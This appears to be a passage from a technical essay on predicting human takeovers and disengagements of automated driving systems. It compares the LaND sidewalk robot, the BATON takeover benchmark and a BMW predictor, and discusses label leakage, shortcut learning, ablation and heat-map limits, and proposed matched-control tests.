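The robot's predictor is a CNN followed by an LSTM. The only image it uses is the current one, so it must infer from that image where each future steering command would take the robot.

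A disengagement cuts a recorded sequence short, but the planner uses predictions for all $H$ steps. The researchers fill the missing steps with actions drawn at random from the dataset and label those steps as disengaged, so the network learns that no later action can undo a disengagement.

To choose a path, the planner looks for the commands with the lowest total cost:

$$C = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\left(\hat d_{t+h} + \alpha\,\lVert a_{t+h}-g\rVert^2\right).$$

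Here $\hat d_{t+h}$ is the predicted disengagement probability at step $t+h$, $a_{t+h}$ is the planned command, $g$ is the desired direction (such as left at the next junction), and $\alpha$ sets how much the direction matters. The test routes had no junctions, so the researchers set $\alpha$ to zero.

This leaves the expected number of steps that the robot would spend disengaged. In a ten-step sequence, a failure certain to occur at the third step would count as 8 disengaged steps, and one at the ninth would count as 2. The planner therefore delays failures it cannot avoid, which leaves time to find a better path. It evaluates 8,192 candidate sequences, starting from its previous solution, and executes only the first command of the resulting sequence. Then it takes a new image and plans again.

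The balanced training batches inflate the predicted probabilities, but this does less harm here than in a warning system because the planner compares commands in the same scene and does not need an alarm threshold.

### What the sidewalk tests showed

The researchers compared the robot's planner with two other methods trained on the same data. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded steering commands, except those within two metres of a disengagement. Kendall and colleagues' method uses a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and penalties. It compresses each image, then learns to steer from a penalty of 1 for every disengagement. The last column below shows the 2.3 km of new sidewalk divided by each average distance.

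| Method | Average distance before a disengagement | Implied disengagements in 2.3 km |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Kendall and colleagues' method | 2.0 m | 1,150 |
| Behavioural cloning | 13.4 m | 172 |
| *LaND* | 87.5 m | 26 |

A third of *LaND*'s runs went further than 50 metres, and one passed 400 metres. Neither of the other methods ever reached 50.

This is better evidence of action-conditioned prediction than a high AUC on recorded drives would be, because the sidewalks were new and a predictor that ranked bad steering commands as safe would have driven the robot into obstacles. However, the researchers report only how far the robot drove, which doesn't show whether its probabilities were well calibrated.

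The margin over the other methods is harder to interpret. The training data came from these same methods and from *LaND* itself, which together failed every nine metres. Behavioural cloning copies the driving in its training data, so without an expert to imitate it will drive poorly. Kendall and colleagues had not released their code, so the researchers assembled a version from existing components. They also did not add random steering while collecting data, as they note many such methods do. The results show that a disengagement predictor can make good use of poor driving, but not that it would beat imitation of a skilled driver.

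In a second experiment, the robot drove 1.3 km of new sidewalk, trained on the additional data and drove the same 1.3 km again. The average distance before a disengagement rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, which implies about 13 disengagements on the first drive and 6 on the second. If nothing had improved and each disengagement was equally likely to fall in either drive, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six. The robot had also trained on this sidewalk before the second drive, so part of any improvement could come from memorizing that stretch.

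### From sidewalks to roads

The robot could learn quickly because its failures were frequent and mostly harmless. At the illustrative rate of one disengagement every half hour, a car would need 963 hours of driving to collect 1,926 disengagements. A car's policy also avoids most bad manoeuvres, so the predictor has few examples of their consequences, and developers cannot collect more by letting a car steer at random in traffic.

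The robot's choice was also simpler than a car's, because its network controlled only its direction and the planner could not reduce the predicted risk by slowing down. A car's planner that could change speed and minimised only predicted disengagements might choose to stand still almost everywhere. Developers would also have to reward progress and decide how much extra risk to accept for a shorter trip.

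A predictor for a slow robot among hedges and parked bicycles needs only a single image, because most obstacles will still be there a second later. On a road, the predictor needs the speeds of other vehicles, which take several images or a speed sensor to measure. It must also predict how those vehicles will respond to each candidate action, because the outcome depends on both. If the car pulls out, an oncoming driver may brake, and the risk of pulling out depends on whether that happens.

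A planner that searches through many candidates also tends to pick one whose risk the predictor has underestimated. If all 8,192 candidates had the same true risk and the predictor's errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate would typically be almost four standard deviations too low. The effect is smaller in practice because real candidates resemble one another, but it grows with the number of candidates and the size of the predictor's errors. The robot could correct such mistakes by acting on them, failing and training on the result. In a car, a safety driver would have to prevent an accident each time.

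A more cautious use would keep the existing planner and let the predictor choose only among a few plans that have passed the planner's own checks. *LaND* suggests something similar as future work, with the predictor compensating for the weaknesses of an existing navigation system. The short list would give the predictor fewer chances to choose a plan whose risk it underestimates, and the planner's checks would rule out most reckless manoeuvres.

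Developers could first run such a predictor in a test fleet without letting it affect the driving. They would learn how often it ranked another plan above the one the car followed and whether disengagements were more common when it did, but not what would have happened under the other plan. To study that, they would need either a simulator, which has the difficulties of counterfactual replay, or a trial in which the car sometimes follows the plan the predictor ranks highest.

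## Recognising a takeover under way and foreseeing one

A predictor that runs silently in a test fleet can score well merely by detecting takeovers that the driver has already begun. If the driver's foot is already on the brake, a model can predict that automated control is about to end without any information about the road. *BATON* is a good public test of how much this matters because it evaluates the same model with and without the driver's pedal and steering signals.

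The benchmark contains 162.1 hours of everyday driving by 150 drivers in 99 vehicle models. Assistance was on for 88.8 of those hours, during which drivers took over 1,793 times, or about once every three minutes. A comma device in each car filmed the road ahead and the driver, and logged signals such as speed, steering, pedal use and the distance to the vehicle in front. Five drivers account for 31% of the hours, while 80 recorded less than half an hour each.

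The results are still provisional. In reply to jacky028's *Request for full BATON dataset access* on Hugging Face, one of the researchers said that the ACM Multimedia 2026 conference had not accepted the paper. The team was expanding the dataset and improving its labels and tests for another conference.

### Two tests on the same drives

In both tests, the model receives a five-second window of assisted driving and estimates the probability that the driver will take over within the next three seconds. The detection test's positive examples are windows that end in the three seconds before a takeover. The input includes the driver's pedal and steering signals, even if the driver is already overriding the system.

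For the anticipation test, the researchers withhold six signals, which show whether and how strongly the driver is using the brake, the accelerator and the steering wheel. They also look for the driver's first input in the three seconds before the takeover and keep only windows that end at least one second before it. If the system logged the takeover at time $T$ and the driver's first input came at time $B$, a positive window must end at a time $t$ with

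$$T-3 \;\le\; t \;\le\; B-1.$$

If a driver touches the brake 0.6 seconds before the assistance switches off, the positive windows end between 3.0 and 1.6 seconds before the takeover. If the driver touches the brake 2.2 seconds before, no window meets both conditions, and the takeover drops out of the test. When the researchers find no driver input, they keep windows right up to the takeover.

This filter leaves only 92 of the detection test's 217 takeovers for anticipation, and shortening the gap from one second to half a second raises that only to 96. The simplest explanation is that in the other 121, the driver was already using a pedal or the wheel at least two seconds before the logged takeover.

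### How the answer gets into the input

Drivers' inputs can come so early partly because *BATON* records a takeover only when both the steering assistance and the cruise control are off. Suppose a driver brakes for a slower car, and braking switches off the cruise control while openpilot keeps steering. Ten seconds later, the driver turns into a side street and the steering assistance ends too. *BATON* records the takeover at the turn, although the driver has been controlling the speed for ten seconds.

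Takeovers in stages like this are common. Before the researchers filtered out brief switches, the logs contained 2,224 moments when the last active function turned off. Steering assistance and cruise control ended together in only 244 of them.

The signals that define the label are therefore an obvious source of leakage. The cruise-control flag, for example, indicates that the assistance is already partly switched off. When the researchers tested signals individually, one such flag reached an AUPRC of 0.332, while the best signal they kept reached 0.247. They removed both engagement flags from the official detection test, along with the speed controller's state and commanded acceleration.

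The detection test keeps the driver's own inputs, which can be nearly as revealing. Withholding them alone would not prevent leakage, because braking also slows the car, which shows up in the speed signal. The anticipation test therefore also moves the windows back in time.

*Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* links small steering movements to Autopilot disengagements, and this finding may have the same problem. Turning the wheel is one way to switch off Autopilot's steering, so unless the researchers separated the car's steering from the driver's, some of the link could be the takeover itself.

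### One model, three sets of inputs

The effect of leakage is easiest to see in a single model. The researchers gave XGBoost, the tabular model that also beat openpilot's own forecast, successively less information:

| Inputs | Base rate | AUPRC | Multiple of base rate |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| All signals | 0.120 | 0.520 | 4.3 |
| Without the four automation signals (detection) | 0.120 | 0.478 | 4.0 |
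| Also without driver inputs, and with earlier windows (anticipation) | 0.035 | 0.056 | 1.6 |

Removing the automation signals reduces the model's performance only slightly, probably because the driver's pedal and steering inputs contain much of the same information. The last step removes most of the model's advantage over guessing.

The fall from 0.478 to 0.056 exaggerates the loss, because the base rate falls too. A detector that catches half of the positive windows with 48% precision at a base rate of 12% would have a precision of about 20% at a base rate of 3.5%, if its true and false positive rates stayed the same. The lower base rate could therefore explain a large drop, but not a drop to 0.056.

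Both base rates are also higher than a driver would experience, because the researchers sample a positive window every half second but a negative one every two seconds, and they limit the number of negatives from each route. The three seconds before each takeover make up only about 1.7% of all assisted driving in the benchmark.

Even the detection score depends heavily on the kind of takeover. When the driver already controlled the speed and only steering assistance was still on, the model detected 79% of takeovers. When steering assistance and cruise control ended together, it detected 30%. The researchers consider the second kind the most relevant to safety.

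An earlier version of *BATON*, based on 380 routes instead of 565, had only one takeover test, which included the automation signals. XGBoost reached an AUPRC of 0.653, and the AUC rose from 0.788 with a one-second horizon to 0.854 with five seconds. The researchers concluded that takeovers develop gradually and that driver support might benefit from longer anticipation. In the current version, they describe the 0.653 as inflated by leakage and attribute detection mainly to the driver's inputs. The rise in AUC is therefore no longer good evidence that takeovers can be foreseen five seconds ahead.

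### Trying to see further ahead

The best model in both tests adds the driver's posture. Twice a second, software locates 17 points on the driver's body in the cabin video, and XGBoost receives summary statistics of their positions. Adding posture raises the detection score to 0.514 and the anticipation score to 0.070, which is twice the base rate.

Some of that improvement may come from recognising an earlier stage of the same takeover. A driver who is about to steer may move a hand towards the wheel more than a second before turning it. The model would then be recognising that the driver has decided to take over, without having learned anything about why.

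The researchers also tried longer windows, video and larger networks:

| Predictor | Anticipation AUPRC |
| --- | ---: |
| No information (base rate) | 0.035 |
| XGBoost, 5 seconds | 0.056 |
| XGBoost, 5 seconds, with video features | 0.049 |
| XGBoost, 30 seconds | 0.064 |
| XGBoost, 60 seconds | 0.068 |
| Transformer, 60 seconds, video only | 0.039 |
| Transformer, 60 seconds, all inputs | 0.061 |
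| The same transformer with a teacher | 0.070 |

The video features come from V-JEPA 2, a large network already trained on other video. A smaller network predicts how V-JEPA 2 will represent the next few seconds, and XGBoost receives the predictions, their uncertainty and their errors. A cyclist swerving into the road, for example, should produce a large error. The features did not help predict takeovers, though they considerably improved predictions of when drivers would switch assistance on.

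The transformer is a neural network that learns which moments and signals to combine. In the last row, it learned partly by imitating a teacher model that received the driver's pedal and steering signals, which the transformer itself never received. Even with this training, it did no better than XGBoost with five seconds of posture data.

The scores are uncertain because the test had only 92 takeovers. The researchers resampled the takeovers 2,000 times to get 95% confidence intervals for the AUPRC for whole events, which were 0.019 to 0.041 without posture data and 0.025 to 0.065 with it. These intervals overlap so much that the test alone provides little evidence that posture data helps. However, posture data also raised the score from 0.075 to 0.102 on a separate set of drivers with 160 takeovers.

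Some takeovers seem to be slightly predictable, so the researchers are slightly too pessimistic in describing these results as near chance. On the separate set, the base rate was 0.039, so the model with posture data scored 2.6 times as high as guessing. The researchers had used that set to choose the model's settings, which could inflate the result, but probably not by that much. The event scores also need a different baseline from the 0.035 base rate for windows. If the 16.1 hours of monitored driving were divided entirely into three-second intervals, there would be about 19,000 of them, and guessing would score around 0.005.

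### One false alarm an hour

This small advantage is of almost no use to a driver. The researchers set each model's threshold so that it raised one false alarm per hour, counting each uneventful three-second interval with a warning as one false alarm. At that threshold, XGBoost caught 28% of takeovers in the detection test, with 61 correct detections and about 16 false alarms in the 16.1 hours.

In the anticipation test, the model predicted none of the 92 takeovers without posture data and two (2%) with it. It raised about 16 false alarms in each case.

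Allowing more false alarms barely changes either result. At two false alarms an hour, XGBoost detects 30% of takeovers without posture data and 32% with it, while the share of takeovers anticipated remains at most 2%. The detector seems to find one group of obvious takeovers easily and very few of the others.

At one false alarm an hour, the detector catches 24% of takeovers at least two seconds before the log entry. But many drivers give some input more than two seconds before that entry, so a two-second warning could still arrive after the driver has begun to act.

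### Is the information missing?

Neither larger networks nor longer windows helped, so the researchers conclude that the available signals lack the necessary information. The same methods work when the driver's inputs are included, which is good evidence that limited model capacity is not the cause.

A shortage of training examples could explain why takeovers are harder to foresee than to detect. About 41% of takeovers pass the anticipation filter, and roughly 480 remain for training after some are set aside for testing and choosing settings. The transformer has more than 13 million parameters and must learn from takeovers by many different people in many different cars. The recordings could contain weak patterns that it cannot learn from so few examples. Detection is easier to learn because a pressed brake pedal means much the same in every car.

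The video results are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers did not retrain V-JEPA 2 on takeovers. If its summary of a scene leaves out a faint brake light in the distance, a model that works from the summary cannot recover it, although a person watching the video might see it.

Wang and Zhou provide some evidence of useful information for predicting disengagements in at least one situation, when a car is closing on the vehicle ahead. They studied *looming*, the speed at which the car is closing divided by the distance between the two vehicles. Closing at 5 m/s from 50 metres away gives a looming value of 0.1 per second. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 takeovers and used it to estimate how much looming a human driver would have allowed. When looming in the assisted car exceeded that estimate, a disengagement was more likely to follow than in similar approaches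 from the same drives.

This result is an association and does not test warnings. The main analysis excludes cases with driver input before the car began to close on the vehicle ahead, but that rule alone would not exclude cases where the driver began to act later in the approach. Still, the result suggests that the recordings contain at least some early signs. If only a small share of takeovers follow such an approach, a model trained on all kinds of takeover could easily miss the pattern.

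The road camera faces forwards, and the researchers acknowledge that the benchmark lacks a complete view of the surrounding vehicles. A lorry drifting over from the next lane may worry the driver before it enters the camera's view.

The driver's intentions are probably an even larger gap. The researchers found a driver's input in the three seconds before 92.5% of takeovers. These takeovers were not necessarily all matters of convenience, since braking to avoid a crash also counts as input. But if planned turns, stops and lane changes are as common in *BATON* as in Wang and Zhou's collection, the driver's route matters a great deal. The model still receives the turn signal in the anticipation test, but a driver may not use it early enough, or at all. The destination from a navigation system might help more than another camera.

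Two inexpensive experiments could test the researchers' explanation. In the first, they would train the same model on a quarter, half and all of the training drivers. If the anticipation score were still rising when all the drivers were included, more data would probably help. In the second, they would show people the filtered windows and ask which ones led to a takeover. If people did clearly better than the model, the model would be missing information that the video contains.

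### Why BMW's result looks so different

BMW's final predictor caught 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead. The best anticipation model in *BATON* catches 2% of takeovers less than three seconds ahead. These results seem to contradict each other, but they come from very different tests:

| | BMW predictor | *BATON* anticipation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles | One company's development cars | 99 production models |
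| Supervisors | Safety drivers | Ordinary drivers |
| Positive label | Disengagement by the system or the safety driver | Any lasting switch to manual driving |
| Positive examples | Any part of the last 10 s | Last 3 s, ending at least 1 s before the driver acts |
| Negative examples | Random clips of uneventful driving | Windows more than 5 s before the next takeover |
| Share of positives in the test | 50% | 3.5% |
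| Test set | Clips from the same fleet and area | Drivers absent from training |
| Main measures | Accuracy, AUC | AUPRC, recall at a fixed false-alarm rate |

Much of the contrast comes from measuring the two results differently. BMW's 86% came with a false positive rate of up to 15%, or roughly one false alarm a minute, whereas the 2% figure is for a limit of one an hour. Nobody has published how many disengagements the BMW predictor would catch under the hourly limit.

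Converting the BMW result to the lower base rate of 3.5% gives a fairer comparison. At that rate, a predictor with a recall of 86% and a false positive rate of 15% has a precision of about 17%. If its precision is at least as high at stricter thresholds, its AUPRC would be at least 0.15. This is more than twice the best anticipation model's 0.070, so some of the gap remains.

The choice of negative examples probably explains much of the remaining difference. Suppose a car approaches a difficult junction and the driver takes over in the middle of it. A warning six seconds before the takeover is correct in the BMW test but a false alarm in the anticipation test, because the takeover is more than five seconds away. A model that recognises difficult junctions but cannot tell exactly when the driver will act would do well in the BMW test and poorly in the anticipation test.

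BMW's random clips also let a model benefit more from recognising the type of road. In the anticipation test, the limit on negatives rises with the number of takeovers on a route. If the researchers apply the formula literally, routes without takeovers contribute no negatives. Many negatives then come from the same drives as the takeovers, so knowing that the car is on a busy street helps less. According to MfgRobots, the BMW image model learns to detect generally challenging situations such as a busy city street, which would help it when negatives are sampled at random.

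The data splits could add to the difference. BMW's test clips may come from streets that also appear in the training data, whereas the anticipation test uses drivers, and almost always cars, that do not. For detection, testing on later drives by drivers in the training data raises XGBoost's score only from 0.479 to 0.532, but anticipation might depend more on a driver's habits because it cannot rely on pedal use.

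There are also reasons to think BMW's disengagements really are easier to foresee. Safety drivers have instructions to watch for unsafe driving, while ordinary drivers may take over to reach a car park. BMW's labels also include system-triggered disengagements, which follow engineers' rules. Kuhn and colleagues also worked with a single company's fleet, whereas the cruise controls in the anticipation test come from many manufacturers, and a weakness in one may not exist in another.

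BMW's predictor also received the car's complete planned path, which the policy had calculated using its own view of the surrounding traffic. The anticipation model receives only openpilot's desired curvature and acceleration. But the BMW predictor was nearly as accurate with just the front camera and vehicle state, so the planned path cannot explain the whole gap, and the lack of side and rear cameras is not a convincing explanation either. Label leakage is also unconvincing, because it should hardly affect predictions made seven seconds ahead.

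### Exchanging the tests

Researchers with access to the *BATON* recordings could start by applying BMW's method to them. They would take the ten seconds before each takeover, add an equal number of random clips from assisted driving, and divide the clips at random into training and test sets. They would test a new classifier on the first three seconds of each clip, then repeat the test with uneventful driving from the same routes in place of the random clips. If accuracy was around 80% in the first test and fell sharply in the second, BMW's success could owe a lot to distinguishing hard roads from easy ones. If accuracy was close to 50% from the start, the cars, supervisors, labels or inputs would be more likely explanations.

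A second experiment would be more decisive, but only BMW could run it. The company would test its predictor on complete drives, on roads not in its training data, using only data from at least one second before the safety driver's first input. It would set the threshold at one false alarm an hour and count system-triggered and driver-triggered disengagements separately. If the predictor still predicted a large share of the driver-triggered ones several seconds ahead, test-fleet disengagements would be more predictable than ordinary takeovers. If it predicted only a few per cent, the 86% would mostly reflect how BMW sampled its clips and how many false alarms it allowed.

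## Which cues the predictors use

If BMW's predictor mostly recognises difficult roads, the clips it gets right and wrong should show signs of this. Kuhn did not test this directly, but he published the car's average motion before disengagements, the speed and steering during each predictor's errors, and heat maps for the image networks.

### Slow cars and left turns

On average, the BMWs drove more slowly in the clips that ended in a disengagement than in the uneventful ones. They braked increasingly hard from about six seconds before the disengagement, and their speed fell noticeably in the last three. They also steered further to the left, and their turning rate fluctuated more. Kuhn links the steering to left turns at junctions, which are harder than right turns on German roads.

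The state predictor is already right in about three quarters of cases seven seconds ahead, before this braking has begun. It must therefore be using earlier differences, such as a lower speed throughout or more turning, both of which are typical of city streets.

Kuhn concludes that the predictor learned to treat low speed as a sign of failure, and the predictor's errors also support this. In the uneventful clips, the car was going almost twice as fast on average when the predictor was right as when it raised a false alarm. In the failure clips, the car was going over 50% faster when the predictor missed the failure than when it caught it. A rule such as "warn below 30 km/h" would likewise raise false alarms in slow clips and miss failures in fast ones.

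The rule probably involves more than a speed threshold, however. The car's planned paths, which cover about three seconds, averaged 34.2 metres in uneventful clips and 30.9 metres in failure clips, which correspond to planned speeds of roughly 42 and 38 km/h. Speeds on a mix of city streets and motorways vary by far more than this difference within each kind of clip, so a threshold alone would separate the two poorly.

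The car was mostly turning left during both false alarms and missed failures. A predictor that warned in every left turn would raise false alarms there but would not miss failures, so this predictor seems to be unreliable in left turns rather than using them as a cue.

### What removing an input can show

Kuhn used an ablation to check whether the state predictor needed all five measurements, removing one at a time and retraining the network.

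| Removed measurement | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | ---: |
| Turning rate | 4.3 |
| Speed | 4.1 |
| Steering angle | 4.1 |
| Sideways acceleration | 3.7 |
| Forward acceleration | 2.7 |

A loss of only 4.1 points might suggest that speed is a minor cue, but the five measurements are physically linked. In a steady turn, sideways acceleration $a_y$, speed $v$ and turning rate $\omega$ are related by

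$$a_y = v\,\omega,$$

so a network without the speed signal could still work out the speed whenever the car turns. The original predictor could rely heavily on speed, and the retrained one could do almost as well by reconstructing it.

Forward acceleration is an even clearer case, because it is the rate at which speed changes. A network that receives the speed ten times a second already has nearly all of that information, yet removing forward acceleration still lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. Either the network did not learn to calculate acceleration from speed, or accuracy varies by a few points from one training run to the next. The other four losses are at most 1.6 points larger, or about eight of the 510 test clips, so the order of the table is little evidence of which cues matter more.

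A single ablation can make an informative cue look useless. In *BATON*, adding features from the road and cabin video to the vehicle and driver signals lowered a takeover detector's AUPRC from 0.479 to 0.460. But a detector given only the video features reached 0.365, three times the base rate, so the video clearly contains relevant information.

A better test of "slow means failure" would leave BMW's trained predictor unchanged and alter the speed in recorded clips. The other measurements would have to change too, or the predictor would receive motion that no car could produce. For example, if engineers doubled the speed but kept the steering angle the same, they would have to double the turning rate and forward acceleration and quadruple the sideways acceleration. If the predicted probability of failure then fell, that would show that the predictor responds to the car's speed. Measuring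 how much of its accuracy depends on this response would take a second test, in which engineers give all the clips the same average speed.

### How the image networks could measure speed

The ResNet-50 image predictor was also wrong more often when the car's speed was unusual for the type of clip. The car was going much more slowly in the failures the predictor caught than in the uneventful clips it classified correctly.

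The network receives no speed signal, but its difference images are a good indicator of speed. When the car stands still, buildings and parked cars cancel out. At 50 km/h, the camera moves almost 14 metres between images, and the same objects leave strong light and dark patches. Kuhn suggests that the network learned how much the images usually change before a disengagement and how much they usually change in uneventful driving.

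BMW could test this with its existing recordings. If engineers built the difference images from frames half a second apart instead of one second, the scene would appear to move at half the speed. A rise in the failure probability would be good evidence that the network uses apparent speed.

The image network tended to classify clips with a lot of steering as uneventful, while the state predictor made both false positives and false negatives in left turns. This difference may be one reason why averaging the two predictors worked so well.

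The planned-path predictor's errors had almost the same average speed as its correct predictions, so not all of BMW's predictors use low speed as a cue for failure. The combined predictor's errors show no clear pattern, but they amount to only about 57 clips' worth of predictions, split between misses and false alarms. So few errors could easily hide a moderate dependence on speed.

Even the planned paths may indirectly measure speed. Kuhn's support vector machine used only their length and bend, and length over a fixed time is planned speed. The measure of bend may depend on speed too. Kuhn's formula defines it as the average angle between successive steps of the path, and it was about 25° in uneventful clips. A moving car that turned 25° every tenth of a second would complete almost two full circles in three seconds, so the figure may really be the sum of the angles, as a caption indicates.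 If it is an average, nearly stationary cars may have inflated it, because their planned points lie so close together that tiny errors produce large angles.

### Heat maps of traffic lights and a crane

Kuhn also used *class activation maps*, which are heat maps of the regions that contributed most to a network's score for a class. The last convolutional layer of a CNN produces many small feature maps. Let $A_k(x,y)$ be the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and let $w_k^{c}$ be the weight that connects this map to the score for class $c$. The heat map for that class is

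$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^{c}\,A_k(x,y).$$

If one feature map has a value of 4 where a traffic light appears, and its weight for "failure" is 0.5, it adds 2 to the heat map at that position. In ResNet-50, the average of the heat map over all positions equals the raw score for the class, apart from a constant. AlexNet has several layers between its feature maps and the scores, so no weights connect them directly. Kuhn instead used gradients, which measure how much the score would change with a small change in each feature map.

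He shows heat maps for four test images, two from failure clips and two from uneventful ones. All four networks classified these images correctly. In the failure images, the bright regions included traffic lights, cars ahead and a crane at a construction site. In the uneventful images, they included the car in front and the empty road. ResNet-50's heat maps were concentrated in one region per image, while AlexNet's were scattered over areas with no obvious relevance.

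These cues are plausible, but four correct examples cannot show what the networks usually rely on. Examples of false alarms would have been more informative. If the traffic light was also the brightest region in a false alarm at a quiet junction, the network might be recognising junctions in general.

More examples would not show why a region is highlighted. When a traffic light is highlighted, the network could be responding to the light itself, the junction around it, or how quickly the light moved across the image. ResNet-50's final feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells for the whole image, and each cell also depends on pixels far outside its own area.

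Showing only the map for the predicted class can also highlight regions that don't affect the prediction. The softmax probability depends on the difference between the two raw scores, so a traffic light that adds 2 to both the "failure" score and the "success" score appears bright in either heat map but has no effect on the probability. This may well happen, since a traffic light was also bright in MobileNetV2's heat map of an uneventful image. Subtracting one class's map from the other's would remove such regions.

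Finding out whether the traffic light affects the prediction requires editing the images. Engineers could paint the light out of all four camera images, rebuild the difference images and check whether the failure probability falls. They could also insert a traffic light into images of an open road.

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, ran a similar test inside networks that control robot arms. They split a network's internal activity into thousands of features and named some after what was happening when they were active, such as the arm moving down. Then they held one feature at a high value while the robot ran. In one network, for twelve of fourteen kinds of movement, this raised the share of steps in which the arm moved in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. Holding random features at equally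 high values did not steer the arm.

The experiment shows what causes a policy's actions rather than a failure predictor's output, but BMW could run the same kind of test on its image network by holding a feature that responds to traffic lights at a fixed value and measuring the change in predicted failure probability.

### How random clips make the task easier

If 80% of the disengagement clips showed a city junction but only 20% of the random uneventful clips did, a model that recognised only junctions would catch 80% of disengagements with a false positive rate of 20%. Its accuracy would be 80% and its AUC 0.8, although it could not distinguish a dangerous pass through a junction from a safe one.

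In a balanced test, the accuracy of such a model is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_f-p_u}{2},$$

where $p_f$ and $p_u$ are the shares of failure clips and uneventful clips that contain the cue. To match the state predictor's 78.2%, the two shares would have to differ by about 56 percentage points. That seems possible for something like "slow city driving". To match the combined predictor's 89.1%, they would have to differ by 78 points, for example 90% against 12%. One crude cue is unlikely to be that good, so the combined predictor probably uses several cues or something more specific.

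Machine-learning researchers call this kind of problem *shortcut learning*. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) divides an observation into a feature $u$ that should determine the answer and a shortcut $v$ that merely tends to accompany it. A model is likely to use $v$ if it is easier to learn, even if $u$ predicts the answer better. Applied to disengagements $d$, a predictor free of shortcuts would satisfy

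$$P(d \mid u,v)=P(d \mid u).$$

In the example given there, a robot learns to pick up an object by recognising a background texture that always appeared with it. Junctions are a less clear-cut case because they do make driving harder, and a warning system should take them into account. But training on random clips does little to make a model learn subtler signs, and the test score does not show whether it has learned any.

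More data of the same kind would not help much. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of shortcuts in robot policies, reports that more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant variation. Another 10,000 random clips would mostly show ordinary driving, whereas a few hundred safe passes through difficult junctions might force the model to learn something new. Removing the speed signal is not an obvious solution either, since a closing speed that is harmless at one distance can be dangerous at another.

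Another approach is to train the model to do well on the group where it performs worst, instead of on average. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method by Sagawa and colleagues that does this but requires someone to label each example's group. For BMW, the logged speed would provide these labels automatically. The important groups would be slow uneventful clips and fast failures, and reporting accuracy for each would already be an improvement.

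### Matching the junction and the speed

A *matched control* would remove the advantage a predictor gets from recognising difficult places. For each disengagement, engineers would look for a pass without one in which the same software drove through the same junction, in the same direction and at a similar speed. They would then compare the predictor's scores for the two passes. A predictor that recognises only the junction would give both passes about the same score.

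The result could be a single number, the share of pairs in which the predictor scores the failure higher:

$$A_{\text{matched}} = P\big(s_{\text{failure}} > s_{\text{match}}\big).$$

As with AUC, a score of 0.5 is what chance would give. With 100 pairs, luck would typically move the score by about 0.05, so 0.65 would be fairly convincing evidence that the predictor detects something about the particular pass.

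BMW may already have suitable recordings, because its logs contain planned paths in world coordinates. To test predictions made seven seconds ahead, engineers would note where the car was seven seconds before the disengagement and end the matching clip at the same place. They should match the speed only up to that point. If they also required the same braking afterwards, or the same car cutting in from the right, they could remove the signs that the predictor is supposed to find.

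The matches would not be perfect. A more cautious safety driver might have taken over during the uneventful pass too, so using the same driver for both passes would help. Junctions the fleet crossed only once would have no match, so the result would apply only to familiar roads. Kuhn reports no matched test, so it is unclear how much of the 89.1% would remain under one.

### Recognising the driver or the car

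Ordinary drivers have different habits, so a predictor may also take the shortcut of recognising a person or vehicle from the training data. Even without drivers' names, it could do this from typical speeds, posture or the way a particular car reports its signals.

*BATON* tested how much this matters by splitting the data in two ways. In one split, all the test drivers were new to the model. In the other, the model trained on earlier drives by the same people and was tested on later ones. The table shows the AUPRC for predicting when drivers would switch automation on and for detecting takeovers. The GRU is a recurrent network similar to an LSTM.

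| Model | Switching on: new drivers | Switching on: known drivers | Takeovers: new drivers | Takeovers: known drivers |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| XGBoost | 0.236 | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.532 |
| XGBoost with posture | 0.258 | 0.465 | 0.514 | 0.567 |
| GRU | 0.202 | 0.351 | 0.280 | 0.414 |

When XGBoost is tested on drivers who also appear in its training data, its score for predicting when they switch automation on nearly doubles, but its takeover score rises by only about 0.05. This makes sense because people differ in where they like to use assistance, while takeover detection relies mainly on pedal and steering inputs. The researchers conclude that takeover detection depends far less on who is driving. The GRU results support this conclusion less well because the takeover score rises by 0.13, although the GRU's score on new drivers varied considerably between training runs.

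Some of these gains may have nothing to do with driver identity. AUPRC depends on the base rate, and the base rates for the known-driver tests are not given. In a third split, which held out vehicle models, XGBoost scored 0.360 for switching automation on, compared with 0.236 for new drivers. Most drivers in the vehicle-model test were probably new too, because only 4 of the 150 drivers were recorded in more than one model. Unless those four supplied much of the test data, testing on different people and cars can be enough to change the score by more than 0.1.

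The researchers also compared test drivers whose vehicle model appeared in the training data with those whose model did not. Scores for the first group were higher in one task and lower in the other, so there is no consistent sign that recognising the vehicle model helps the predictors.

None of these comparisons covers takeover anticipation. A model trained to anticipate takeovers might learn that one driver always takes over before a certain kind of exit, which would be useful in that driver's car but would not help a new owner.

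Among robot failure predictors, *ActProbe* (2026) comes closest to identifying a similar shortcut. It reports that the internal features of robot policies mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour. Small failure predictors trained on these features cannot easily separate the two, which limits how well they work on other tasks. A comparable test for BMW would use streets outside the training data. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the predictor had learned what particular streets look like. Even if the drop were small, the predictor might still be recognising junctions in general.

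## Policy weakness or scene difficulty

Even a predictor that only recognises junctions may have learned something about one driving policy, if that policy handles junctions worse than others would. A single fleet's logs cannot settle this. The risk in any window depends on three things:

$$P(\text{disengagement}\mid\text{scene},\ \text{policy},\ \text{supervisor}).$$

Within one fleet, scenes change constantly and supervisors change from shift to shift, but the driving policy stays the same between software updates. If policy A drives every car, the predictor's target is the risk of disengagement under A, averaged over the fleet's supervisors. That target is specific to A, but a model that only ranked scenes by how hard they are for any driver could come close to it.

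### A worked example with two policies

In an invented example, policies A and B each drive through 1,000 windows on calm roads and 1,000 at junctions.

| | Disengagements, calm roads | Disengagements, junctions | Rise |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Policy A | 2 | 20 | 10 times |
| Policy B | 2 | 5 | 2.5 times |

From A's log alone, engineers would find a tenfold rise at junctions and might conclude that A is bad at them. B's log shows that part of the rise also affects another policy:

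$$10 = 2.5 \times 4.$$

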